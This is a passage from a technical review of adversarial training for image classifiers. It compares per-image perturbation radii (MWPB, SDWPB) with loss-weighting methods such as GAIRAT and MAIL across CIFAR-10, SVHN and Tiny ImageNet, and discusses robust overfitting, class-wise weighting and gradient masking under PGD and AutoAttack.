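|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.21% | 56.12% | 54.95% | 51.92% |
| MWPB-AT | 86.82% | 59.18% | 57.36% | 54.16% |
| SDWPB-AT | 86.09% | 59.36% | 57.04% | 54.08% |
| TRADES | 84.70% | 56.30% | 54.51% | 53.06% |
| MWPB-TRADES | 86.09% | 59.10% | 57.04% | 54.38% |
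| SDWPB-TRADES | 85.62% | 58.99% | 57.01% | 54.49% |
| MART | 84.17% | 58.10% | 54.51% | 51.11% |
| MWPB-MART | 85.70% | 60.65% | 56.78% | 53.80% |
| SDWPB-MART | 85.31% | 60.71% | 56.82% | 53.88% |

Under AutoAttack, MWPB adds 2.24 points to AT, 1.32 to TRADES and 2.69 to MART. MART started lowest and gained most, so the gap between the best and worst of the three methods shrinks from almost 2 points to no more than 0.6. MWPB and SDWPB perform almost equally well, even though SDWPB never reduces a radius below 8/255. Smaller radii for misclassified images therefore do not seem essential to the gain.

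More of the gain measured with PGD remained under AutoAttack for AT and MART than for TRADES. MWPB-TRADES gained 2.80 points under PGD but less than half of that under AutoAttack. Weighting also raised accuracy under two attacks that use no gradients, by 1.0 to 3.1 points for MWPB, and all the models were more accurate under these attacks than under AutoAttack. Neither result suggests gradient masking. Weighting also improved robustness to Euclidean perturbations, which the models had not trained on. Under AutoAttack with a Euclidean radius of 128/255, MWPB raised accuracy by 2.0 to 2.7 points.

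MWPB was also ahead at other test radii, by 1.6 to 3.5 points under twenty-step PGD at 6/255, 10/255 and 12/255. The absolute accuracies at the larger radii are probably too high. AT's accuracy fell by only 11 points between 8/255 and 12/255, whereas a ResNet-18 trained with AT in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* lost 18 points over the same interval under GAMA, a stronger, 100-step gradient attack.

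The next table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for the ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Base method | Unweighted | MWPB | SDWPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 47.95% | 49.96% | 50.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.96% | 50.73% | 50.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 47.63% | 49.53% | 49.45% |
| SVHN | AT | 45.94% | 49.73% | 48.58% |
| SVHN | TRADES | 46.45% | 50.11% | 50.23% |
| SVHN | MART | 43.60% | 48.45% | 49.45% |
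| Tiny ImageNet | AT | 17.91% | 19.75% | 20.45% |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 16.82% | 18.15% | 18.34% |
| Tiny ImageNet | MART | 19.18% | 20.51% | 20.81% |

All 18 comparisons favour the individual radii. Natural accuracy rose in every case on Tiny ImageNet and fell slightly in every case on SVHN.

MWPB and SDWPB also improve robustness when combined with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. On the WideResNet-34-10, AWP alone reached 53.92% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.02% when combined with MWPB and 56.22% with SDWPB.

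### How much comes from the schedule?

The weighted models differ from their baselines in training schedule as well as in radii. They train at a uniform 4/255 for the first 80 epochs, while the baselines train at 8/255 from the start. Fakorede and colleagues did not test this schedule with a single radius for all images after epoch 80. They did test different values of α, and at α = 0.1 the radii are nearly uniform, all between 7.2/255 and 8.8/255. Each cell below gives natural accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack for the WideResNet-34-10.

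| Training | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 86.21% / 51.92% | 84.70% / 53.06% | 84.17% / 51.11% |
| MWPB, α = 0.1 | 88.93% / 51.67% | 86.82% / 53.76% | 88.21% / 52.16% |
| MWPB, chosen α | 86.82% / 54.16% | 86.09% / 54.38% | 85.70% / 53.80% |

With nearly equal radii, TRADES gets 0.70 points of its 1.32-point gain, and MART gets 1.05 of its 2.69. AT gets none of its gain and is slightly less robust than its baseline. The schedule, or something else the weighted runs share, may therefore account for about half of TRADES's improvement and two fifths of MART's.

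The schedule's clearest effect is on natural accuracy, which is 2 to 4 points above the baseline at α = 0.1. Raising α reduces this gain but improves robustness. For AT, raising α from 0.1 to 0.58 lowers natural accuracy by 2.1 points and increases accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points. MWPB-AT still beats AT on both measures because its initial gain in natural accuracy is larger than the later loss.

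This way of dividing the gain is imperfect because a higher α raises the average radius as well as the differences between images, since most training images have positive margins once the network fits them well. The results may also be slightly inflated, because the rows for the chosen α values repeat the main results, which suggests that the test scores guided the choice. The effect can't be large for AT, where α = 0.70 gives 54.14% and α = 0.85 gives 54.02%. At α = 1.2, accuracy drops to 53.50% under AutoAttack but reaches its highest value, 59.69%, under PGD, so tuning α with PGD alone would have led to too high a value.

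The SVHN results for TRADES are harder to attribute to individual radii. With α = 0.15, all the radii lie between 6.9/255 and 9.3/255, yet MWPB adds 3.66 points. AT gains almost the same amount, 3.79 points, with α = 0.50 and a much wider range of radii. A slow start could matter more on SVHN because 8/255 is a large radius there. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* treats only 4/255 as imperceptible on SVHN because many of its images have low contrast.

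Fakorede and colleagues tested AT without the first phase on the WideResNet-34-10.

| Method | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWPB-AT, no first phase | 84.39% | 58.71% | 53.87% |
| MWPB-AT, with first phase | 86.85% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| SDWPB-AT, no first phase | 83.09% | 59.19% | 53.84% |
| SDWPB-AT, with first phase | 86.02% | 59.36% | 54.08% |

Without the first phase, MWPB-AT is still 1.95 points more robust than AT under AutoAttack, but its natural accuracy is 1.8 points lower. For AT, this test and the one at α = 0.1 indicate that the robustness gain comes from the radii and that the schedule preserves natural accuracy. There is no such test for TRADES or MART, where the schedule seems to matter more.

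Even without the first phase, MWPB starts with nearly equal radii, which spread out only as the network becomes confident. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.10, so all margins are near zero and all radii are near 8/255.

Other experiments with changing radii give little reason to expect a large gain in robustness from starting with a small radius. Pang, Yang and colleagues (*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, 2020) trained AT models while raising the radius from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. On a WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was between 51.70% and 52.06%, compared with 52.19% at a constant radius. However, their warm-up was much shorter than 80 epochs, and they tried it only with AT, which also shows no benefit at α = 0.1.

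Fakorede and colleagues justify the first phase by citing *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), which found that large radii make the loss harder to minimise. In that paper's experiments, raising the radius gradually worked over a wider range of learning rates than keeping it constant. But the final radius was 0.4 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), about seven times the largest radius that MWPB uses on CIFAR-10.

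A warm-up can also have the opposite effect. IAAT starts training at the full uniform radius before it adapts each image's radius, which makes the early attacks stronger than they would otherwise be, whereas the warm-up used with MWPB makes them weaker. When Balaji and colleagues tested IAAT on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-32-10, the warm-up raised accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 13.71% to 24.36% and lowered natural accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80%.

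### The strength of the baselines

Small training details can change robust accuracy by as much as MWPB does. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on a WideResNet-34-10 and changed only the weight decay, from 0.0002 to 0.0005. Over five runs, the retrained model averaged 53.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a natural accuracy of 85.49%. Fakorede and colleagues used the same weight decay for their TRADES baseline but reached only 53.06%. MWPB-TRADES beats their baseline by 1.32 points but Pang and colleagues' by only 0.44.

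AT is less affected. The WideResNet-34-10 that Pang and colleagues trained with AT reached 52.19%, close to the 51.92% baseline, so MWPB-AT still leads by about 2 points. These comparisons use results from two codebases with different learning-rate schedules, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

### One larger radius for every image

Part of the gain may also come from training on attacks that are stronger on average. Fakorede and colleagues did not train a model with a single larger radius, but two other papers did. The table shows robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack or, in the first three rows, a similar mixture of strong attacks.

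| Source and network | Method | Training radius | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncovering the Limits*, WideResNet-28-10 | AT | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| | AT | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% |
| | AT | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| *Scaling Adversarial Training*, ResNet-18 | AT | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% |
| | AT | 10/255 | 79.38% | 48.68% |
| | AT | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% |
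| | TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% |
| | TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% |

A radius 1.2 times the usual one added 1.01 points on the WideResNet-28-10. The figure for 8/255 is an average of ten runs, while each of the others comes from whichever of two models did better on validation images, which gives them a slight advantage. With 500,000 extra training images, the gain shrank to 0.36 points. On the ResNet-18, AT gained only 0.10 points at 10/255, while MWPB-AT gained 2.01 points on the same type of network. A larger uniform radius therefore explains at most about half of MWPB's gain for AT, if results carry over between these training set-ups.

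*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* adds, without giving figures, that larger radii did not help TRADES in the same way. It suggests that TRADES may already control the trade-off between robustness and natural accuracy. The derivation supports this because, when the radii are small, increasing them acts like increasing β, which is already tuned. In *ExGrad* (2026), raising β from 3 to 9 increased the accuracy of TRADES under twenty-step PGD by 2.9 points and lowered its natural accuracy by 2.5 points. MWPB-TRADES, however, gained natural accuracy, so MWPB must do more than increase the effective β.

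The derivation fails for TRADES at 16/255. Doubling the radius should act like quadrupling β, which would lower natural accuracy and raise robust accuracy. Natural accuracy did fall, by 5 points, but robust accuracy also fell, by 14. Other settings may have differed between the two runs, because the comparison tuned the methods trained at smaller radii to keep natural accuracy near 80%. Even so, radii this large are clearly outside the range where the small-radius rule helps.

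A schedule could make a larger uniform radius more useful. The method in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* builds on TRADES and increases the radius to 16/255 during training. With the method's other special components removed, the growing radius gave 77.16% natural accuracy and 50.49% accuracy under the GAMA attack at 8/255, compared with 71.64% and 47.59% for a constant radius of 16/255. Every image had the same radius at any given time, so the schedule alone raised accuracy under GAMA by 2.9 points, although the constant 16/255 is a weak baseline.

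*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) similarly argues that a uniform radius of 8/255 is too aggressive in the first epochs and may be too conservative in the last. Its schedules change the radius for all images together, and some go above 8/255 before returning to it.

### Work since 2024

There seems to be no independent replication of MWPB or SDWPB as of December 2026. Newer papers adapt the radius in other ways. In *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025) adjust it for each image and each training iteration, and criticise IAAT and MMA for relying on heuristic or static estimates of robustness. In *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training*, Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have the network learn how to combine several signs of vulnerability, whereas MWPB uses only the margin.

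*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) constrains the size of the adversarial loss, so the radius adapts to the current state of the network. This is more direct than estimating the necessary radius from the margin, as MWPB does. The paper reports large gains in robustness over AT and reduced robust overfitting. Its argument also implies that a rule tuned on one network may not suit another, because the same radius affects networks of different capacity differently. The limited evidence on MWPB is reassuring on this point, since α was tested on WideResNet-34-10 and the smaller ResNet-18 still gained between 1.8 and 2.0 points with all three base methods.

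## Should hard or easy examples get more?

Published loss-weighting and radius-weighting methods favour opposite kinds of example. GAIRAT and MAIL give their largest weights to images near or beyond the decision boundary, and Wang, Liu and colleagues call the images that a model already gets wrong "the most critical". MWPB gives images near or beyond the boundary the smallest radii. Fakorede and colleagues reason that a vulnerable image needs only a small perturbation to become a useful adversarial example, while a robust image needs a larger perturbation.

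Both choices beat AT under PGD on a ResNet-18. MAIL raised accuracy from 48.91% to 55.25% under a 100-step attack, and MWPB raised it from 52.72% to 56.25% under a 20-step attack. Neither rule comes from a theory of which examples matter. According to *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022), work on margin-based loss weights has mostly involved designing heuristic functions.

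### What each kind of weight changes

Like the loss itself, the gradient that AT computes for an image splits into a natural part and a part that the attack adds. With a loss weight ω and a radius r times the usual one, the straight-line approximation gives

gradient ≈ ω · (natural part + r · attack part)

A loss weight ω scales both the correctness and stability parts of the loss, while a radius r scales only the stability part. A method could therefore set ω above 1 and r below 1 for image C, the deer, to put more weight on correcting the network's mistake while requiring less stability around the image.

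The next table shows the force on the true class's logit for the three invented images. The MWPB column assumes that each logit changes in proportion to the radius.

| Image | No attack | AT | MAIL-AT | MWPB-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ship) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.70 |
| B (cat) | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| C (deer) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.87 | 0.93 |

MWPB barely reduces the force on the deer, because most of that force comes from the mistake on the natural image. Even a radius of zero would leave a force of 0.80. So although MWPB gives hard examples the smallest radii, the network still learns a great deal from them. MWPB mainly affects the ship, raising the force on it from 0.40 to 0.70.

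Loss weights and radii also differ in their effect after long training. When a linear model can separate its training data, loss weights eventually stop affecting the boundary, which ends up as far as possible from the nearest points. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, prove that adversarial training with a single radius converges to the same boundary. Unequal radii would move it. If two points from different classes face each other across the boundary, and one has a radius larger by 1 than the other, the boundary shifts half a unit away from the point with the larger radius, so that it lies midway between the edges of the two perturbation balls.

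### Where the two rules contradict each other

Splitting the gradient removes the conflict only for the natural part. MAIL multiplies the attack part of the deer's gradient by 1.97, and MWPB multiplies it by about 0.79. For the ship, MAIL's factor is 0.0007 and MWPB's is about 1.64. The two rules therefore give different weights to stability around both images, and the ship's weights differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

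The conflict is sharper in TRADES because MAIL-TRADES weights only the KL term, which has no natural part. At small radii, MAIL multiplies the deer's KL term by 1.30 and the ship's by 0.55, while MWPB multiplies them by 0.71 and 2.04. The two rules move the weights in opposite directions, so at most one rule can be right.

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* avoids this conflict in GAIR-TRADES by weighting the natural loss, which does not depend on the perturbation radius. A network could therefore train with larger natural-loss weights on hard images and larger radii on easy ones.

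### The case against hard examples

Liu, Huang and colleagues measured the difficulty of each training image by its average adversarial loss over a training run. They trained three ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs, each on 10,000 class-balanced CIFAR-10 images: the easiest, the hardest or a random selection. Under PGD training at 8/255, the network trained on the easiest images showed no robust overfitting. The one trained on random images overfit, and training on the hardest images failed, with even more severe overfitting. Ordinary training on hard images still produced a usable classifier, so the failure is specific to strong attacks.

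In a second experiment, they trained on the full dataset and tracked ten groups of images sorted by difficulty. The network fitted the easy groups first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hard groups while robust error on test images rose. The timing suggests a link, but the lower learning rate affects every image, so it could cause both changes.

The subset experiment is stronger evidence, but it removes the easy images that normally accompany the hard ones. Some of the hardest images are also ambiguous or mislabeled, so bad labels may account for part of the damage. Hard images can still be useful. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the training set step by step, starting with the easiest images, the added data improved robustness as long as they stopped training early.

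The harm from training on hard images seems to grow with the radius. Liu, Huang and colleagues estimated an upper bound on how quickly each network's output can change as its input changes, which indicates how vulnerable the network may be. At a radius of 2/255, the bound for the network trained on the hardest images was 12 times that for the network trained on the easiest. The ratio was 19 at 4/255 and 39 at 8/255. An upper bound can be far from the true value, but the trend supports smaller radii for hard images. The team found that IAAT gives hard images smaller radii, and they credit this for its resistance to overfitting.

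*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* describes unsuitable labels near the decision boundary, which offer a reason for the effect. A label is more appropriate over a smaller ball, which would explain why the paper found no robust overfitting at small radii. On this account, MWPB helps a hard image by shrinking the region where its label has to hold, while MAIL makes the network memorise the unsuitable label faster.

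The paper also tested co-teaching, in which two networks each select training images for the other, leaving out those that seem mislabelled. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 48.49% accuracy under AutoAttack, well above AT but about a point below the paper's own method, which keeps every image and penalises departures from past predictions. So it may be better to train the network to be less confident on hard images than to discard them.

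Liu, Huang and colleagues tried the reverse of GAIRAT's weighting as well. They multiplied each image's loss by p_y(x'), the probability that the network gives the true class under attack. AT's force on the true class's logit then becomes

p_y(x') · (1 − p_y(x'))

This is largest at a probability of one half, so the rule gives most weight to images whose outcome is uncertain and little to confident successes or complete failures. The forces on the ship, cat and deer are 0.24, 0.16 and 0.05 before normalisation.

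They added these weights to a fast form of adversarial training that reuses each image's perturbation from the previous epoch. On a WideResNet-34, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.15%, compared with 44.48% for the published model trained without them. Replacing the fixed labels with a running average that included the network's own predictions raised accuracy to 51.17%, a gain over the published model four times as large. The published model's result came from the RobustBench leaderboard, so other differences in training may have contributed to either gain.

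The team also fine-tuned a robust WideResNet-34 on extra data for five epochs. AT reached 56.99% under AutoAttack with their example weights and a KL term, and 55.49% with neither. They think the KL term helps on hard images because it uses the network's own prediction as an easier target in place of a label the network cannot fit. As in MART, the cross-entropy on x' still pushes the network towards the true label.

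### The case against easy examples

Yu and colleagues blame images with small adversarial losses, and their removal experiments seem to contradict the findings on hard images. Part of the disagreement comes from how they define a small loss. Their method for raising small losses applies to every CIFAR-10 image with a loss below 1.5, which means a true-class probability above 0.22. An image with a probability of 0.25 for the true class and 0.60 for another class falls in this group, even though the attack has fooled the network and MAIL would give the image a large weight.

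The two teams also measured difficulty over different periods. Liu, Huang and colleagues averaged the loss over the whole run, while Yu and colleagues used its current value. An image can therefore be hard on average but have a small loss by the end, once the network has memorised it. This fits the finding that the most harmful small-loss images were those whose loss became small after the learning rate dropped, and the fast late fall in the losses of the hard groups. Neither team checked whether the harmful images were the same ones as in the hard groups.

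The removal experiment is also compatible with this reading. Yu and colleagues excluded an image's contribution to a batch whenever its current loss was in the chosen small-loss range, but the image could return when its loss rose. This limits how closely the network can fit any image, including one that was hard at the start. Their weaker intervention only reduced the losses of such images, and it may have failed because it let the fitting continue.

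Robust overfitting continued after Yu and colleagues removed large-loss images, even though co-teaching helped. This difference is harder to explain. It is only a guess, but removing the hardest images may have left many moderately hard ones for the network to memorise.

Both sides cite the absence of overfitting at small radii. Yu and colleagues argue it shows that small losses do no harm when the attack is weak, while the memorisation paper argues it shows that labels are more appropriate in small perturbation balls. The observation fits both explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them.

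*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) measured how closely networks fit their training images. Under AT with a ResNet-18, more than 40% of the images had a loss below 0.5 after the first drop in the learning rate. With the version of Yu and colleagues' method that perturbs the network's parameters, the share was 20% at epoch 200, and the average true-class probability was about 0.4, compared with at least 0.5 under AT. Adding a cross-entropy term on natural images raised natural accuracy but lowered robust accuracy and increased the share of small losses. These figures support a link between close fitting and lost robustness, but don't show which images are responsible.

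MWPB is consistent with both explanations. It gives easy images larger radii, which keeps their losses from becoming very small, and hard images smaller radii, which reduces the need to memorise unsuitable labels. MAIL and GAIRAT are consistent only with the first explanation, since they almost stop training on easy images but give more weight to the others.

Liu, Huang and colleagues treat GAIRAT's weakness against attacks designed for it as further evidence that favouring hard images is wrong. But in the loss-scaling experiment by Yu and colleagues, the weights favoured easy images and the network was still fragile. A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way scored 64.73% under PGD but 35.00% under AutoAttack, while AT scored 55.57% and 52.13%. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop under AutoAttack to sensitivity to attacks that rescale the logits. Steep loss weights can evidently make a network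 fragile in this way whichever examples they favour.

### Weighting whole classes

A class can be hard because its images resemble those of another class or because it has few training images. Methods that weight by class address both cases, and here too some give hard classes more weight while others give them less.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, tried to reduce the gap between easy and hard classes by changing the labels. Earlier methods with this aim, such as FRL and DAFA, adjust both the loss weights and the radii of classes. Zhao, Chen and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a target probability of 0.80 for the true class in every image, then used 0.95 for hard classes and 0.65 for easy ones. Under PGD, accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% and 30.9% to 30.2% and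 39.1%, while the average barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

With softened labels, the force on the true class's logit is the target minus the current probability. For an image with a probability of 0.60 under attack, it is 0.35 in a hard class and 0.05 in an easy one. Sharper labels for hard classes can be compatible with the memorisation account, which calls for less confidence on hard images, because a hard class contains many images with good labels. The low target for easy classes also stops the network from fitting them too closely, as Yu and colleagues would recommend. The chosen checkpoint had the best combination of average and worst-class accuracy, so the experiment shows that labels can move robustness between classes but provides little evidence about how to raise the average.

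Among methods that set a radius for each class, CFA makes the same choice as MWPB. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, give its rule as

ε_c = (λ + robust accuracy of class c) · ε

where λ is a constant. If λ is 0.5, a class with 60% robust accuracy gets a radius of 8.8/255 and a class with 20% gets 5.6/255.

RobustLT, a method for datasets in which some classes are much rarer than others, goes the other way. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, enlarge the radius for rare classes and reduce it for common ones. With n_c images in class c and K_c the size of the largest class divided by n_c, the radius is

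ε_c = ε · (1 − a + a · √(log K_c) / m)

Here, a sets the strength of the adjustment, and m is the average of √(log K) over all training images. Suppose one class has 900 images and another has 100, with a = 0.1 and ε = 8/255. The common class gets a radius of 7.2/255 and the rare class gets 15.2/255. The average over all images is 8/255, so unlike SDWPB, the rule does not make training attacks larger overall.

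A larger radius around rare-class examples pushes the decision boundary away from them, which helps because networks trained on imbalanced data tend to neglect the rare class. Zhang, Guo and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose inputs contain strong features, which an attacker cannot reverse, and weak ones, which an attacker can. If the training radius lies between the average sizes of the weak and strong features, training shifts weight from the weak features to the strong ones. Larger radii therefore help only up to a limit, beyond which even the strong features become unreliable.

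Zhao, Min and colleagues compared these methods on a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. Their own method, CGRm, uses RobustLT's radii and increases the loss weights and KL coefficients of classes that do badly under attack.

| Training | What gets more | Robust accuracy, all classes | Robust accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Nothing | 26.28% | 13.19% |
| CFA | Radius for classes that are already robust | 29.76% | 16.31% |
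| RobustLT | Radius for rare classes | 30.88% | 18.60% |
| CGRm | Radius for rare classes, loss weight for weak ones | 35.31% | 27.93% |

CFA and RobustLT both improve on AT, although they set radii by opposite principles. RobustLT does better on rare classes, as intended, but the overall difference is only about one point. RobustLT also raises its radii gradually from zero, and CFA also adjusts the regularisation of each class and how it averages the network's parameters. CGRm corrects the natural loss for class size and penalises frequent confusions between particular classes, so the table does not isolate the effect of its loss weights.

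Zhao, Min and colleagues point out that rarity and difficulty are different. A rare class may be easy to separate, and a common one may overlap with its neighbours. A method can therefore give larger radii to rare classes and smaller radii to ambiguous images. MWPB cannot distinguish rarity from difficulty because it uses only the network's confidence. On a dataset with classes of unequal size, it would probably shrink the radii of rare classes and move the boundary towards them.

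### Weights that slightly favour low losses

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive weights that favour easy examples from a different goal. They want to raise the probability that a network withstands a random perturbation, whereas AT aims at the worst one. Their method, PAT, generates training examples by adding noise to the steps of an attack and penalising distance from the original image. It then weights each example by

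w = exp(−t · loss)

and divides by the total for the batch. With cross-entropy, this equals p_y(x') raised to the power t. The same formula covers several other rules. AT has t = 0, the weights of Liu, Huang and colleagues have t = 1, and the doubly robust method has t = −1 when its constant r is 1. On the three invented images, the weights are as follows after rescaling to average 1.

| Image | t = −1 | t = 0.001 | t = 1 |
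|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.19 | 1.001 | 2.12 |
| B | 0.56 | 1.000 | 0.71 |
| C | 2.25 | 0.999 | 0.18 |

The derivation also contains a factor for each image that grows with the image's vulnerability and offsets the low weight on hard examples. PAT omits this factor because it requires too much computation. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir warn that without it, a large t would reduce the weights of hard examples almost to zero, and they suggest t = 0.001. They argue that even this small value guards against outliers and wrong labels.

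At that value, the weights are too nearly equal to have much effect. The deer's weight is only 0.25% below the ship's, and an image with a true-class probability of one in a million would lose about 1.4% of its weight. The paper nevertheless reports sizeable differences from adding or removing the weight. The columns marked "random" give the probability of withstanding random perturbations at the largest scale tested.

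| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 45.80% | 77.03% | 24.04% | 58.99% |
| AT with the weight | 45.81% | 75.97% | 22.74% | 62.21% |
| PAT without the weight | 32.15% | 79.81% | 16.92% | 63.98% |
| PAT | 32.53% | 80.62% | 17.26% | 67.12% |

(The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 and the CIFAR-100 network a WideResNet-50-2.)

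Adding the weight to AT lowered robustness to random perturbations on CIFAR-10 but raised it on CIFAR-100. Natural accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 49.55% to 44.87%, but the weights are so close to equal that ordinary variation between training runs is a more plausible cause than the weighting. The paper attributes PAT's lower accuracy under PGD to the reduced weight on extreme examples. But PAT loses just as much accuracy without the weight, so the loss must come from the way it generates its training examples.

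## Do the gains from loss weighting survive stronger attacks?

Most of the gains disappear under stronger attacks. On a ResNet-18, GAIRAT and MAIL-AT are about six points more robust than AT under PGD, but both are less robust than AT under AutoAttack. Weighting the KL term in TRADES works better, although part of that gain comes from a larger penalty on every image.

### How the scale of the logits can mislead PGD

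Gradient masking can occur when the loss gradient rounds to zero, changes erratically, or points away from the nearest misclassified input. Adversarial training can cause masking by itself, because a failed attack lowers the training loss whether or not the network has become more robust. Typical signs are that a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than PGD, or that changing the attack's loss exposes many new errors.

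With cross-entropy, much depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose an attacker multiplies every logit by a positive number a before computing the probabilities. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so any image that fools the scaled network also fools the original one. But the gradient that guides the attack becomes

∇ₓL = a · Σ over k ≠ y of p_k · (∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y)

where p_k is the probability of class k after scaling. Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself with a strength proportional to p_k. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry, so the overall size of the gradient doesn't matter unless it rounds to zero. The balance between the wrong classes does matter.

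Suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.30 for the true class, 0.20 for the top rival and 0.0625 for each of the other eight classes. The rival is the easiest mistake to cause, but it receives only 29% of the weight in the attack's gradient, and the rest is spread over the other eight. If the attacker multiplies the logits by 10, the rival's share rises above 99.9%.

The same scaling weakens the attack when the prediction is confident. For image A, the ship, it raises the true class's probability from 0.90 to within a trillionth of 1, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit rounds to zero.

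### The test on GAIRAT

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) applied this scaling to WideResNet-32-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attack with restarts runs 40-step PGD five times.

| Training | Twenty-step PGD | Twenty-step PGD, logits × 10 | PGD with restarts | PGD with restarts, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
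| AT | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| FAT | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

The unscaled figures come from the original papers, so they may belong to different training runs, but Hitaj and colleagues also tried scales from 0.01 to 100 on their own copies of the models. AT and FAT were least accurate at a scale of 1, and GAIRAT at a scale of 10. An attacker can try every scale and keep the most damaging one, which leaves GAIRAT at 43.27% and AT at 46.08%. GAIRAT is then almost three points less accurate than AT, although it was about seven points more accurate under ordinary PGD.

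Hitaj and colleagues explain the result by saying that scaling restores a gradient that had become too weak. The formula suggests otherwise, since larger logits shrink the gradient on any image that the network classifies correctly by a clear margin. GAIRAT's network probably has low confidence in its predictions, so plain cross-entropy splits its gradient among too many wrong classes. Kanai and colleagues' finding that GAIRAT's logit gaps cluster near zero supports this. The weights are a plausible cause, because training does little to widen an easy image's logit gap once that image has almost no weight.

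Hitaj and colleagues note that 200 PGD steps with a very small step size barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so more steps would not have revealed the problem. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does reveal it. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues tested WideResNet-34-10 networks with this attack. GAIRAT's accuracy was 51.97% under Square Attack and 57.09% under 100-step PGD, even though PGD can use gradients. Normally PGD lowers accuracy more, as it did for AT, which had 54.45% accuracy under PGD and 60.12% under Square Attack.

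No network trained on one attack will resist every other attack, but AT trains on the same PGD examples as GAIRAT and loses far less accuracy when the attack changes. Training on the other attack doesn't help GAIRAT either. When *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* combined GAIRAT's weights with Carlini–Wagner examples, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack still dropped.

### AutoAttack results by base method

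Wang, Liu and colleagues provide the most complete comparison of loss weights across AT, TRADES and MART. They report accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs.

| Base method | Unweighted | GAIRAT's weights | MAIL's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 44.90% | 33.35% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 48.10% | 44.40% | 50.60% |
| MART | 48.40% | 46.00% | 47.20% |

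Five of the six weighted versions are less robust than their base method. GAIRAT's weights reduce robustness most in AT, where they can remove an easy image from training almost completely. They reduce it less in TRADES and MART, where other loss terms keep such images contributing to training. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the same paper reports GAIRAT three points higher in its comparison of κ with the margin, and *Local Reweighting* measured GAIR-TRADES at only 35.29%.

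MAIL-AT's deficit of 0.68 points is close to the variation between runs, but its baseline is weak. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues trained AT on the same type of network with nearly the same settings and got 47.92%. *Local Reweighting* got 48.57% for AT. MAIL-AT is about four points behind those baselines.

Results for the separate attacks show where the apparent gains come from. "Automatic PGD" is AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD.

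| Method | 100-step PGD | Automatic PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 48.91% | 47.70% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 54.81% | 50.95% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL-AT | 55.25% | 53.20% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 52.37% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 53.68% | 52.92% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

A better attack step size lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by about four points, while the Carlini–Wagner loss lowers it by fifteen. Most of the overestimate therefore comes from using cross-entropy as the attack loss, as it did for MART. AT is more accurate under Carlini–Wagner than under PGD, but GAIRAT and MAIL-AT are less accurate. Replacing κ with a margin makes the overestimate much smaller but does not remove it.

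### Why MAIL-TRADES gains

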